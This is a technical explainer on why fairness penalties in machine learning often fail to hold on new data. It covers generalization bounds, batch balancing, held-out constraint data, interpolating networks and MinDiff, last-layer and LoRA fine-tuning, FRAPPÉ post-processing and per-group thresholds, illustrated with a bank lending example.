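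*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) notes that ignoring estimation error can also hide small but real disparities in large groups, and that bootstrap intervals are unreliable for extremely small samples. *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* (2025) shows that common classification metrics are biased in ways that depend on sample size, so comparing a large group with a small one can exaggerate or hide a disparity. It proposes a test called MATCH to check whether a small group's result could be due to chance.

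### The bound on the error

Laakom and colleagues proved a series of upper bounds on the generalization error. For demographic parity, the simplest version is

error ≤ √( n/2 × E[(1/(n₀ + 2) + 1/(n₁ + 2))²] × I )

where n is the number of training cases and E is an average over training samples. I is the mutual information between the trained model and the features and groups of its training cases, or how much someone could learn about those cases by examining the model. If the model does not depend on its training data, I is zero and the model cannot overfit. Outcomes do not appear because demographic parity does not use them.

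The sum in the inner brackets is the most the gap can change when one training case changes. In the bank's data, a person in group 0 contributes at most 1/202 to the gap. Replacing that person with someone from group 1 can also change the other term by 1/802, for a total of about 0.006.

For equalized odds, the corresponding limit is 2/(c + 2), where c is the number of cases in the smallest combination of group and outcome. Here that is the 20 defaulters in group 0, so the limit is 2/22, or about 0.09. This is slightly too high because it counts the smallest combination twice. The largest possible change is 1/22 + 1/82, or about 0.06, when a defaulter in group 0 becomes a defaulter in group 1. Either way, one person can move the equalized odds gap about ten times as much as the demographic parity gap.

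Suppose that I is 1 nat (about 1.4 bits), a tiny amount of information for a model to hold about 1,000 people. The bound for demographic parity is then 0.14 with groups of 200 and 800, and 0.09 with two groups of 500. The bound for equalized odds is 2.03, which is useless because the sum of two gaps can never exceed 2.

A neural network's weights can contain a lot of information about the training data, so even the demographic parity bound may be too loose to be useful. The researchers therefore derived a tighter version that replaces the weights with the difference between the fairness gaps on two halves of the 2n cases, only one of which the model trained on. If the gap is usually smaller on the training half, this difference helps someone guess which half that was, but it doesn't help if there is no overfitting.

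The answer is either yes or no, so the information is at most ln 2, or about 0.69. For the bank's group sizes, this version of the bound is at most about 0.23. In the experiments, it stayed above the measured error and correlated strongly with it.

The bound is less useful to a bank with one finished model because it limits the average error over many training samples, not the error of a particular model. The researchers needed 1,050 training runs to evaluate it at each point. They also had to estimate the mutual information, and chose the most robust of the four estimators they compared.

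### Balancing the batches

For a given number of cases, the bound is lowest when the groups are the same size, so Laakom and colleagues tried *batch balancing*, in which half of each training batch comes from each group. The table gives the demographic parity gap on test data without and with balancing, for the largest training sets (2,500 cases for COMPAS and 20,000 for Adult).

| Penalty | COMPAS, gender | COMPAS, race | Adult, gender | Adult, race |
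|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.026 → 0.003 | 0.017 → 0.005 | 0.038 → 0.020 | 0.084 → 0.063 |
| HSIC | 0.098 → 0.008 | 0.055 → 0.016 | 0.026 → 0.007 | 0.086 → 0.018 |
| Prejudice remover | 0.136 → 0.126 | 0.151 → 0.142 | 0.026 → 0.007 | 0.031 → 0.006 |

Balancing narrowed the gap in every case, sometimes by a factor of ten. The prejudice remover improved only slightly on COMPAS but a lot on Adult.

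It is less clear that balancing works by reducing overfitting. The table shows test gaps, not the difference between training and test gaps. The bound depends on how many different people from each group are in the training set, which balancing the batches does not change because it only repeats people from the smaller group more often. The gains were also smallest where overfitting was worst. With 250 COMPAS cases and gender as the attribute, the gap fell only from 0.056 to 0.042 for the difference in means and from 0.101 to 0.059 for HSIC.

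A simpler explanation is that balancing makes the penalty stronger and less noisy. In a batch of 256 with a 20/80 split, the penalty estimates the smaller group's average from about 51 people, and balancing raises this to 128. Balancing this split also multiplies HSIC by 2.4, which has the same effect as raising λ.

The smallest gap in the table, 0.003, is surprisingly low given the sampling noise. If each run used 2,500 test cases, as the pairing of cases implies, even a perfectly fair model would have an average gap of at least 0.032 times the standard deviation of its scores. An average gap of 0.003 therefore requires a standard deviation of about 0.1 or less. In the COMPAS experiment by Lee and colleagues, the unpenalized model's accuracy implies a standard deviation of about 0.18, assuming the model was calibrated. So the penalty, once strengthened by balancing, probably reduced the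 overall spread of scores as well as the gap. Raising λ without balancing might work as well, so a developer who tries batch balancing should compare models at the same accuracy.

### Guarantees for a trained model

Earlier fairness guarantees already included group sizes, although Laakom and colleagues describe their bound as the first to link fairness generalization explicitly to group imbalance. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) proposed the reduction methods in the OT-FairBoost comparison and proved that the finished classifier's violation of demographic parity on new data typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√(group size). For equalized odds, the size of the group-and-outcome cell replaces the group size. Halving the possible violation therefore takes four times as many people in the smallest group or cell.

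Laakom and colleagues give guarantees that depend on the training algorithm. They use mutual information to measure how much a particular training procedure depends on its data, whereas older guarantees of this kind use the complexity of the whole family of models, which is very large for neural networks.

A bank could ignore the training procedure and test the finished model on new cases. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, point out that no finite sample can establish that a model satisfies equalized odds exactly. They give a test that distinguishes a perfectly fair classifier from one whose true or false positive rates differ between groups by at least α. To be right 95% of the time with α = 0.1, their theorem requires about 10,300 people in the smallest cell. If that cell holds 2% of the population, as the defaulters in group 0 do,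 the bank needs over 500,000 cases. Such theorems are very cautious because they cover the worst case. By a normal approximation, about 1,000 people in each cell would be enough, but the bank has only 20 defaulters in group 0.

Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers*, bring the guarantee into training. Their approach starts with a probability distribution over models, chosen before seeing the data, and measures how far training moves away from it. This distance, called the KL divergence, plays a role similar to that of mutual information. They generalize a guarantee by Luca Oneto and others, which holds with probability 1 − δ:

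true gap ≤ measured gap + √((KL + ln(4√n₀/δ)) / 2n₀) + √((KL + ln(4√n₁/δ)) / 2n₁)

For the bank's groups of 200 and 800 at 95% confidence, the two added terms total 0.20 even when KL is zero, that is, when the model has learned nothing from the data. At a KL of 10 they total 0.31, so a measured gap of 0.01 would guarantee only that the true gap is below 0.32.

Bastian and colleagues derive a tighter bound and an algorithm that minimizes a combination of the bounds on prediction error and on the fairness gap, so the finished model has its own guarantee on both. They classify the results of Laakom and colleagues, Agarwal and colleagues and Woodworth and colleagues as guarantees that apply only after training and do not influence it. Their bound also covers a weighted vote among several models, which always gives the same answer for the same applicant. The older guarantee covers only a classifier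 that picks one of the models at random for each decision.

*Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. A small fairness gap in training carries over to the population if the model's dependence on its training sample grows more slowly than the sample and no group's share of the population shrinks towards zero. The paper also warns that a model can reveal very little about the training cases' sensitive attributes and still overfit their other features. Limiting what a model reveals about people's race or sex, for example for privacy, therefore does not ensure that its measured fairness will hold on new data.

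### Separate data for the fairness term

The problem comes from fitting the model and measuring its fairness on the same cases, so a developer can use different cases for each. Woodworth and colleagues proposed doing this for equalized odds by training a classifier under an approximate fairness constraint on half the data, then fitting a small correction on the other half. The correction consists of four probabilities, each the chance of a final "yes" for one combination of group and initial decision.

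After the training step alone, the gap on new data can grow with the complexity of the family of models, and Woodworth and colleagues constructed a case in which it does. After the correction, the gap no longer grows with complexity, because the correction sets only four numbers and so leaves little room for overfitting. But applying the correction requires knowing each person's group at the time of the decision. The procedure is also mainly of theoretical interest, because the training step involves finding the classifier with the fewest errors, which is impractical for most kinds of model.

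They kept the constraint during training because correcting a classifier only afterward can leave it very inaccurate. Suppose group membership matches the outcome for 95% of people and a legitimate feature matches it for 90%. A classifier trained only for accuracy will use the group and ignore the feature. Correcting it then makes it no better than a coin toss, although a classifier that used only the feature would have been fair and 90% accurate. If training has already reduced the gap to 0.05, the correction raises the error rate by at most 5 points.

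Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, extended the idea to almost any constraint on rates. They train the model's parameters on one dataset while adjusting the constraint weights on a second, much as developers choose other settings on validation data. Ramirez and colleagues also adjusted the weights during training, but they measured violations on the training data. For versions of the method that meet certain assumptions, Cotter and colleagues proved that the difference between the violation on the second dataset and on new data depends on the size of the second dataset and the number of constraints, not on the complexity of the model.

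They then tested a simpler version without these guarantees on four real datasets, with 100 random splits of each. The comparison method used all the training data for both purposes. The table gives results on test data. The violation is the amount by which the model exceeds the worst-violated limit, so a negative number means it met every limit.

| Dataset | Error, shared data | Error, separate data | Violation, shared data | Violation, separate data |
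|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 17.3% | 19.9% | 0.022 | −0.008 |
| Business records | 22.2% | 22.1% | 0.073 | 0.072 |
| Adult | 15.6% | 16.9% | 0.011 | 0.005 |
| COMPAS | 35.3% | 37.8% | 0.038 | 0.004 |

The COMPAS constraint was a form of equal opportunity. Among defendants who reoffended, no group's rate of positive predictions could be more than 5 percentage points above the overall rate. An ordinary network trained without the constraint exceeded this limit by only 0.4 points on its training data but by 4.6 points on the test data. Enforcing the constraint on the same data used to train the network hardly helped, because the network barely violated it there. Enforcing it on separate data nearly eliminated the violation.

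This lowered accuracy on COMPAS by 2.5 points, roughly a quarter of the network's advantage over always predicting that a defendant will not reoffend. That rule would be wrong about 45% of the time. Part of the loss probably comes from fitting the network on half as many cases, and part from meeting a constraint on unseen data that the other network met only on its training data. The experiment does not separate the two effects.

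Separate data did not help with the business records, a Google dataset for predicting whether two descriptions refer to the same business. The task had 19 constraints, including a minimum detection rate for each of 16 countries, and the model still violated at least one by 0.040 on the second dataset. Held-out data can show that a model violates a constraint, but the model may still be unable to satisfy it.

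Cotter and colleagues chose networks larger than these tasks needed because such networks overfit. They also varied the size of the model in an experiment on simulated data. Separate data helped least with a linear model and most with a network of 100 hidden units, the largest they tried.

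## Large networks that fit their training data perfectly

A large enough network can overfit so far that it reproduces every label in its training data. Some fairness penalties then stop working altogether.

### Why a perfect fit switches off a conditional penalty

Suppose a bank trains a network on 100 past loans from each of two groups, and 60 people in group 0 and 30 in group 1 repaid. If the network memorizes these outcomes, it gives every repayer a score of 1 and every defaulter a score of 0. As with the perfect predictor in the hospital example, a conditional penalty is then zero, because scores within each outcome class are the same in both groups. The prediction loss is also zero, and raising λ makes no difference because it multiplies a penalty of zero. The network could still approve 90% of new applicants who would repay in group 0 and 60% of those in group 1, and this gap would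 not affect the training objective.

An unconditional penalty stays positive because the base rates differ. With a Gaussian kernel of length 0.5, the squared MMD over all cases is 0.18. The network can reduce it only by moving some scores away from the correct labels. Suppose the penalty is λ times the difference in mean scores. Lowering one group 0 repayer's score from 1 to 0.99 raises the average log loss by about 0.01/200 and lowers the penalty by λ × 0.01/100. This reduces the total loss only if λ is above 0.5, so at smaller weights the network keeps reproducing every label.

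If λ is above about 0.65, the solution with the lowest penalized loss closes the gap completely. The 60 repayers in group 0 score 0.77, the 70 defaulters in group 1 score 0.23, and everyone else keeps a score of 0 or 1, so both groups average 0.46. But at a threshold of 0.5, the bank still approves 60 people in group 0 and 30 in group 1.

Even a penalty that changes decisions on the training data may not help new applicants. A network that has memorized its training cases can adjust their scores individually, much as Lohaus and colleagues' flexible classifiers did, while barely changing how it scores anyone else.

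### MinDiff on networks of different sizes

Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime*, tested whether this happens to MinDiff, Google's conditional MMD penalty. They applied the penalty to positive examples to equalize false negative rates. They note that the problem affects any fairness measure based on errors or accuracy, but not demographic parity.

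The experiments used two image datasets. Waterbirds consists of pictures of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. The task is to recognize waterbirds, and the background is the sensitive attribute. Most of its 4,795 training images show waterbirds on water or landbirds on land. CelebA has 202,599 photographs of celebrities. The task is to recognize blond hair, and gender is the sensitive attribute. Only 6% of the blond people are men.

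For Waterbirds, the researchers took a fixed, pretrained network, turned its output into between 10 and 10,000 random features and trained only a final layer on them. For CelebA, they trained a whole network and varied its width, the number of channels in its first block, from 1 to 64. Without a penalty, the networks reached the interpolation threshold, the size at which they first fit the training data perfectly, at 400 features on Waterbirds and a width of 11 on CelebA. Beyond it, test error fell again as the networks grew, which is why developers often prefer very large networks.

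On Waterbirds, MinDiff substantially reduced the gap in false negative rates below the threshold but had no effect above it. The table shows the test results for CelebA, averaged over ten runs.

| Width | Error, no penalty | Error, λ = 1.5 | Gap, no penalty | Gap, λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (below threshold) | 4.7% | 5.5% | 48.8 points | 37.1 points |
| 9 (below threshold) | 5.3% | 5.5% | 44.8 points | 42.4 points |
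| 19 (above threshold) | 5.4% | 5.5% | 44.0 points | 41.3 points |
| 64 (above threshold) | 5.0% | 5.4% | 42.5 points | 41.6 points |

The training records are consistent with the explanation. On the training data, a large network's prediction loss and fairness gap both reached zero after about 20,000 of its 48,000 training steps. In a small network the gap stayed positive, so the penalty kept affecting training.

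The CelebA results change less sharply at the threshold than the explanation suggests. MinDiff reduced the gap by about as much at width 19 as at width 9, and only the smallest network in the table improved clearly. Even there, a gap of 37 points remained. Another cause may be that blond men make up less than 1% of the training images. A random batch of 128 contains about one of them, so unless the researchers sampled blond men more often, MinDiff had almost no images of them to compare at any width.

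Veldanda and colleagues also tried batch sizes of 8 and 32. Smaller batches helped only near the interpolation threshold, because their noisier updates make it harder to fit the training data and so move the threshold to larger networks. For a network near the threshold, the batch size could therefore determine whether MinDiff works.

### Early stopping, weight decay and flooding

If a perfect fit disables the penalty, preventing a perfect fit should restore it. Veldanda and colleagues tested three ways to do this:

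- *Early stopping* ends training once the loss on validation data has been rising for some time.
- *Weight decay* adds a penalty on large network weights.
- *Flooding* keeps the prediction loss near a chosen floor b by replacing the loss L with |L − b| + b. When L falls below b, the gradient reverses and pushes it back up.

To compare the methods, the researchers gave each group its own threshold after training. They chose the thresholds that minimized error while keeping the gap in false negative rates to at most 10 points. The table gives the resulting test error on CelebA.

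| Training | Width 5 | Width 19 | Width 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 5.92% | 6.51% | 5.76% |
| MinDiff, λ = 1.5 | 6.36% | 6.54% | 6.07% |
| MinDiff and weight decay of 0.001 | 5.82% | 6.53% | 5.08% |
| MinDiff and weight decay of 0.1 | 6.15% | 5.82% | 6.57% |
| MinDiff and early stopping | 6.37% | 5.63% | 4.70% |
| MinDiff and flooding at 0.1 | 6.30% | 5.25% | 4.67% |

Flooding and early stopping made the largest network perform best. But on Waterbirds, flooding helped only slightly, less than early stopping and weight decay. Weight decay was unreliable on CelebA. At width 64, a weight decay of 0.001 helped when λ was 1.5 but increased the error when λ was 0.5.

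The criterion for early stopping also matters. At width 64 with λ = 1.5, stopping based on the prediction loss on validation data gave an error of 4.70%. Adding the fairness penalty to the criterion raised the error to 6.80%, which was worse than not stopping early.

The CelebA comparison includes no network trained with flooding or early stopping alone, so it cannot fully separate their effects from MinDiff's. With early stopping at width 64, raising λ from 0.5 to 1.5 reduced the error from 5.45% to 4.70%, which suggests that the penalty helped. With flooding, the same change reduced it only from 4.80% to 4.67%, so flooding alone may account for most of the improvement. MinDiff alone was no better than training without a penalty at any of the three widths.

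*Malign Overfitting* (2022) gives a theoretical reason to give up a perfect fit. It studies a simple linear model in which some features are reliable and others are spurious, meaning that their link to the label changes between settings. It proves that any training method that separates the two classes with some margin must rely on the spurious features, even though classifiers that separate the classes using only reliable features exist.

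Early stopping can also make a model fairer without a fairness penalty. Patel, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Dynamics During Training*, followed the language model Pythia-6.9b as it trained and measured bias in how it predicted the gender of people in different occupations. They found that stopping early could make the model 92.5% fairer by their measure, while lowering its accuracy on a word-prediction test by 1.7%.

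### Chest X-rays and face recognition

Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues reported similar failures with other penalties in *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (2021), a year before the MinDiff study. They fine-tuned an image network on about 179,000 chest X-rays to detect five conditions and measured fairness by the difference in AUROC between men and women.

They tried three penalties. The equal loss penalty is the difference between the groups' average prediction losses, the equalized odds penalty compares their error rates, and the disparate impact penalty compares their average scores over all cases. They also trained the network with each penalty calculated on a separate validation set of about 45,000 images. The table averages the AUROC gaps over the five conditions.

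| Penalty | Training gap | Validation gap | Test gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.047 |
| Equal loss | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.028 |
| Equalized odds | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.087 |
| Disparate impact | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.076 |
| Equal loss, on validation data | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.062 |
| Equalized odds, on validation data | 0.003 | 0.009 | 0.091 |
| Disparate impact, on validation data | 0.003 | 0.008 | 0.054 |

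Five of the six penalties widened the test gap compared with using no penalty. The exception, the equal loss penalty on the training data, cut the gap for one condition, consolidation, from 0.088 to 0.016. But differences between age groups grew, an example of fairness gerrymandering. This penalty also reduced the average training AUROC from 0.95 to 0.91 while raising the test AUROC for both sexes, so it may have worked partly by limiting overfitting.

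The test gaps are weak evidence, however, because the test set had only 234 images. If a model's true AUROC were 0.8 for both sexes, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 0.075 for a condition that 15% of patients have and 0.05 for one that 40% have, by a standard approximation. Most of the test gaps are close to this range. On the validation set, which is about 190 times larger, the network without a penalty had a gap of only 0.007, so there was little unfairness of this kind to remove. The X-ray results are better evidence that training gaps are uninformative than that penalties increase unfairness.

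Calculating the penalty on validation data did not even reduce the validation gap. Cherepanova and colleagues conclude that these penalties are poor proxies for differences in AUROC. They let the network's parameters fit the validation data, whereas Cotter and colleagues used their second dataset only to adjust the constraint weights.

The face recognition experiments used more data, with over 185,000 training photographs of 9,177 celebrities and 9,177 test photographs of 1,000 other people. Without a penalty, the smaller network identified 93.2% of the men's test photographs and 88.6% of the women's. An equal loss penalty changed its training gap from 3.0 points in favor of men to 0.5 points in favor of women, but only reduced its test gap from 4.6 to 4.3 points. The penalty also lowered training accuracy from about 96% to 80%, so a perfect fit cannot explain why the test gap barely changed.

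Raising the penalty weight to 1 narrowed the test gap to 4.0 points but lowered accuracy for both sexes, and a weight of 3 made the network useless. When the penalty was calculated on held-out images with a weight of 1, the test gap rose from 4.8 to 6.0 points.

Other changes to the training had similar problems. One required the larger network to separate the women's faces more clearly from each other. This cut the gap from 6.3 to 1.4 points on new photographs of people in the training data, but raised it from 4.2 to 8.1 points on new people.

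*Equal Improvability* (2022) reports no such overfitting in large networks. Its criterion is that rejected applicants in each group should have the same chance of being accepted after a limited effort to improve. But for two of its three penalties, the gap between groups in this chance was 0.015 to 0.018 on the training data and 0.047 to 0.049 on the test data. The networks also had a training error of about 13%, so they had not memorized their data, and the penalties could still affect training.

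### Fine-tuning a pretrained model

Many developers now fine-tune a large pretrained model on a modest amount of their own data. Ordinary fine-tuning can make a model less fair. *Fairness Analysis of CLIP-Based Foundation Models for X-Ray Image Classification* (2025) reports that fine-tuning increased unfairness in all but one of the models it examined.

Pretraining alone does not keep a penalty from overfitting, since it happened with Cherepanova and colleagues' X-ray network, which was also pretrained. A simple remedy is to train fewer parameters. In *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks*, Mao, Deng and colleagues (2023) trained a network on CelebA hair color without a penalty, then retrained only its last layer with an equalized odds penalty. In some versions they used a balanced set of 6,276 images, with equal numbers of blond and non-blond men and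 women. The equalized odds gap is the larger of the differences in true and false positive rates, averaged over 20 runs.

| Training | Training gap | Test gap | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network, with penalty | 0.0 points | 49.9 points | 91.4% |
| Last layer, no penalty | 30.8 points | 32.7 points | 91.3% |
| Last layer, balanced data | 10.0 points | 20.7 points | 90.8% |
| Last layer, with penalty | 17.7 points | 15.3 points | 90.1% |
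| Last layer, balanced data and penalty | 3.1 points | 10.7 points | 89.2% |

When the whole network was trained, the penalty failed as the theory predicts, with a gap of zero on the training data and about 50 points on the test data. When only the last layer was trained, the penalty reduced the test gap both with and without balanced data. This also worked when the frozen network had learned from ImageNet, a large collection of general photographs. On CelebA, balancing the data cut the gap from 41.2 to 11.4 points, and adding the penalty cut it to 6.2.

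Balancing may also correct a flaw in the penalty. Mao and colleagues and Cherepanova and colleagues both write the equalized odds penalty so that it divides a group's missed positives by the size of the whole group instead of its number of positives. In CelebA, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men. The missed-positives part of the penalty is therefore zero if the network misses every blond man and 8.4% of the blond women. In balanced data, half of each group is blond, so the formula compares the error rates correctly.

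In *Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions* (2024), Google researchers applied the last-layer approach to the language model PaLM 2, training a logistic regression on its internal features to detect toxic online comments. Without a penalty, the classifier wrongly flagged comments mentioning Muslims 2.24 times as often as comments mentioning Christians, and comments mentioning Jews 1.71 times as often. Adding the MinDiff penalty improved fairness on test data without much loss of performance, and worked better than prompting the model to be fair. The classifier had 405,130 training comments, so it was unlikely to fit every label. The paper warns that the improvement may not carry over if the data change.

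However, a model can still fit its training data perfectly when only its last layer is trained. Veldanda and colleagues also trained only a final layer on Waterbirds, and 400 features were enough to fit 4,795 images perfectly. Large pretrained models often have thousands of features, so a bank that trains only the last layer on a few thousand loans could have the same problem.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is another common way to fine-tune a large model. It freezes the original weights and trains small matrices that adjust them. In *Fairness-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Medical Glaucoma Diagnosis*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used it to adapt a model with 8.3 billion parameters to 7,000 eye images. Their penalty was the difference between the highest and lowest accuracy among three ethnic categories, Hispanic, non-Hispanic and unknown. On test data, this gap was 3.8 points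 without the penalty, 2.1 with a penalty weight of λ = 0.1, 6.0 with λ = 0.5 and 2.0 with λ = 1.0.

Gu and colleagues suggest that the middle weight overcorrected in favor of Hispanic patients. The percentages imply a test set with 76 Hispanic patients and 108 in the unknown category, so the gap's rise from 3.8 to 6.0 points amounts to one more correct diagnosis among the Hispanic patients and one fewer in the unknown category. The method they recommend, which gives smaller groups more weight, reduced the gap from 3.8 to 1.2 points by diagnosing two fewer Hispanic patients correctly. Each result comes from a single training run, and the models were only about 53% accurate on a yes/no question, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about whether the penalty works.

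Other penalties act on the model's internals instead of its scores. In *FairLLaVA*, Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model that writes reports on chest X-rays. During training, a small classifier learns to predict a patient's age, sex and race from the model's internal representation, and a penalty reduces how much the representation reveals about these attributes. The penalty does not depend on the labels, so memorizing the reports would not bring it to zero. The researchers report that output quality differed less between groups and improved overall. In their experiments, an adversarial method with a separately pretrained classifier made the model forget clinical knowledge.

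*Fairness-Aware Low-Rank Adaptation Under Demographic Privacy Constraints* (Kamalaruban, Burrell and colleagues, 2025) penalizes overlap between two sets of LoRA matrices, one trained for the task and the other to predict the group. On two datasets of faces, the penalty consistently reduced bias and maintained or improved performance, while adversarial training helped only in some cases. The penalty compares weights instead of scores, so it too should still affect training when the network fits its training labels perfectly.

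A developer could also build fairness into the model before anyone fine-tunes it. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) adds a fairness loss while pretraining a model for tables of data. Across ten real-world tasks, the fairness gain persisted through most of training and was largest in the later stages. With a high penalty weight, the model was by far the fairest of the three compared, but also the least accurate.

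Later fine-tuning can erase these gains. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) reports on over 10,000 networks trained on Waterbirds, with fairness penalties applied to the original network, the fine-tuning of its last layer, or both. Fine-tuning could undo the original network's fairness, although the earlier penalty still limited which combinations of accuracy and fairness the later developer could reach. A bank that buys a model trained with a fairness penalty should therefore measure the gaps again after fine-tuning, on applicants not used in either stage of training.

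## FRAPPÉ: the same penalty applied after training

A developer can also leave a trained model as it is and correct its outputs, which is called post-processing. This suits a bank that bought its model and cannot retrain it, and it avoids a full training run for every value of λ the bank wants to try. Most post-processing methods require each applicant's group when the bank makes its decision. FRAPPÉ, a method from Google researchers, avoids this by training a small extra module with the penalties normally used during model training.

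### Separate thresholds for each group

Hardt and colleagues set out the basic method in 2016. To build the correction, the bank needs the scores, groups and outcomes of past applicants, but not their other features. To apply it, the bank needs each new applicant's score and group.

One cutoff per group is enough for equal opportunity. Suppose a cutoff of 0.6 approves 90% of the repayers in group 0 and 75% of those in group 1. The bank can lower group 1's cutoff until it also approves 90% of that group's repayers. Many pairs of cutoffs equalize these approval rates, so the bank searches for the pair whose errors cost it the least.

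Equalized odds also requires the bank to approve equal shares of defaulters in the two groups, and there may be no useful pair of cutoffs that meets both conditions. Each cutoff corresponds to a point on a group's ROC curve, so the two curves must share a point, and they may meet only where the bank approves nobody or everybody. The bank can solve this with a lottery. Suppose the model ranks group 0 more accurately. One cutoff approves 90% of group 0's repayers and 25% of its defaulters, while the bank's best option in group 1 approves 72% and 20%. If the bank approves a random four-fifths of the group 0 applicants above their cutoff, it approves 72% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in that group too. More generally, the bank can set two cutoffs for a group, approve everyone above the higher one and draw lots for the people in between.

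In this example, the lottery refuses loans to 18 more of every 100 repayers in group 0 and does not benefit group 1. Hardt and colleagues see this as a useful incentive for the bank to collect better data on the group it predicts worst, since it can do no better overall than it does for that group.

They also proved that the correction can be close to the best possible. If the score is the true probability of repayment given everything the bank knows, no classifier that satisfies equalized odds has a lower loss than the corrected one. For an imperfect score, the extra loss is at most 2√2 times the score's distance from that ideal. The distance is the largest difference between the shares of people above the same threshold under the two scores, at any threshold and within any combination of group and outcome. At a distance of 0.02, the corrected classifier's error rate is at most 5.7 percentage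 points above that of the best classifier satisfying equalized odds.

### The added module

Ţifrea, Lahoti and colleagues (2024), in *FRAPPÉ*, freeze the trained model and add a correction to its output:

corrected output = frozen model's output + T(x)

Here x stands for the applicant's features and T is a small model, often a linear one. For a classifier, the sum uses the raw outputs, before the conversion to probabilities. Training chooses the T that minimizes

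average distance between corrected and original outputs + λ × R

where R can be any fairness penalty. The distance takes the place of the prediction loss. It does not involve outcomes, so the bank can compute it on applicants whose loans are still running. The penalty still needs group labels for some people, and a conditional penalty needs their outcomes too. New applicants do not have to state their group, because T works from the features. If the bank wants a different λ, criterion or sensitive attribute, it only has to train T again.

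For linear and logistic regression, Ţifrea and colleagues proved that this objective differs from the usual penalized objective only by a constant. Both therefore lead to the same model, whatever the penalty and λ. Linear regression shows why. If f_base is the linear model with the smallest squared error on the training data, then for any other linear model f with the same features,

average (f − y)² = average (f_base − y)² + average (f − f_base)²

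The first term on the right does not depend on f, so minimizing the squared error plus a penalty is the same as minimizing the distance from f_base plus that penalty.

In the simplest case, the bank must predict that every borrower will repay the same share of the loan, and four borrowers repaid 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The best prediction is 0.5, with an average squared error of 0.05. Predicting 0.6 raises the error to 0.06, and the increase of 0.01 is the squared distance between 0.6 and 0.5. For logistic regression, the KL divergence between the two models' predicted probabilities replaces the squared distance.

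The proof does not cover neural networks, so the evidence for FRAPPÉ there comes from experiments in which Ţifrea and colleagues put linear corrections on top of three-layer networks.

### Comparisons with other methods

Ţifrea and colleagues tested MinDiff, the reduction method for equalized odds, and a demographic parity penalty that Cho and others published in 2020. They used the Adult and COMPAS data, records of 23,000 US high-school students and exam scores from Brazil. They traced the trade-off between error and fairness for each method and for its FRAPPÉ version. The two curves were similar on all four datasets.

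FRAPPÉ was much faster. On Adult, tracing MinDiff's curve took 85.4 minutes, while the FRAPPÉ version took 11.7 minutes, including the time to train the frozen model. For the demographic parity penalty, the times were 113.4 and 14.8 minutes.

The module can also correct models that cannot be trained directly with a penalty because they do not learn by following a gradient, such as random forests. Ţifrea and colleagues compared FRAPPÉ on these models with FairProjection, a strong post-processing method that adjusts each group's scores differently. They measured unfairness as the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates. Compared with FairProjection, FRAPPÉ could reduce this measure by 53% on Adult, 37% on COMPAS, 32% on the US student data and 50% on the Brazilian data, while increasing prediction error by no more than 2%.

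FRAPPÉ's advantage probably comes from using people's features. A method that uses only the score and the group must treat two people alike if they share both. FRAPPÉ can treat them differently, and on Adult its corrections depended strongly on features that help predict income, such as marital status, even among people of the same sex.

### Group labels for fewer than 50 people

MinDiff was meant for services that know the group of only some users, so Ţifrea and colleagues tested it with very few group labels. They computed the prediction loss on the whole Adult training set but the penalty on only 0.1% of it, fewer than 50 people, for whom they kept group labels.

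With plenty of labels, MinDiff kept the gap in false positive rates low on both training and test data. With 0.1% of the labels, the training gap soon vanished, but the test gap kept rising during training. The network had equalized the scores of a few dozen people without treating anyone else more fairly.

Early stopping did not solve the problem. Ţifrea and colleagues compared the penalty with a deliberately crude baseline that keeps the original model's decision with probability p and otherwise gives the person the favorable outcome. With 0.1% of the labels, MinDiff with early stopping struggled to beat this baseline. FRAPPÉ reached similarly small gaps with much less prediction error, and it beat MinDiff even without early stopping.

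Ţifrea and colleagues attribute this to separating the two tasks. A network trained on both objectives at once has a single stopping point, so stopping early enough to protect the fairness term can leave it undertrained on prediction. With FRAPPÉ, the frozen model has already learned the prediction task from all the data, so the developer can regularize the correction separately.

The size of the module may also matter. In this test it had one layer of 64 units, while the full network had three layers of 128. The experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations, and it covers only one dataset and one penalty. But the result is consistent with the last-layer experiments on photographs, where a penalty overfitted much less when it could change only a small part of the network.

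### Thresholds on the most accurate model

The strongest evidence for correcting after training comes from *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023). They trained 11,000 models on six tabular datasets and found that setting separate thresholds for each group on the most accurate model matched or beat every other method they tested.

They argue that earlier comparisons had two flaws. Researchers often compared methods built on different underlying models, so an apparent gain in fairness could come from a better model. Researchers also required post-processing to equalize error rates exactly, while the competing methods left a gap.

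Cruz and Hardt fixed the second flaw with a linear program that finds the best thresholds for any permitted gap. Permitting a small gap can also remove the need for a lottery. In one of their examples, a gap of 0.05 was enough.

They introduced "unprocessing" to address the first flaw. Suppose a plain model is 81% accurate with a gap of 0.30, and a fairness method is 78% accurate with a gap of 0.05. Neither is better on both measures. Unprocessing sets the fair model's group thresholds to maximize accuracy, ignoring fairness. If the fair model then reaches only 80%, the plain model has the better scores, and we would expect the plain model to be at least 78% accurate once its thresholds are set to leave a gap of 0.05.

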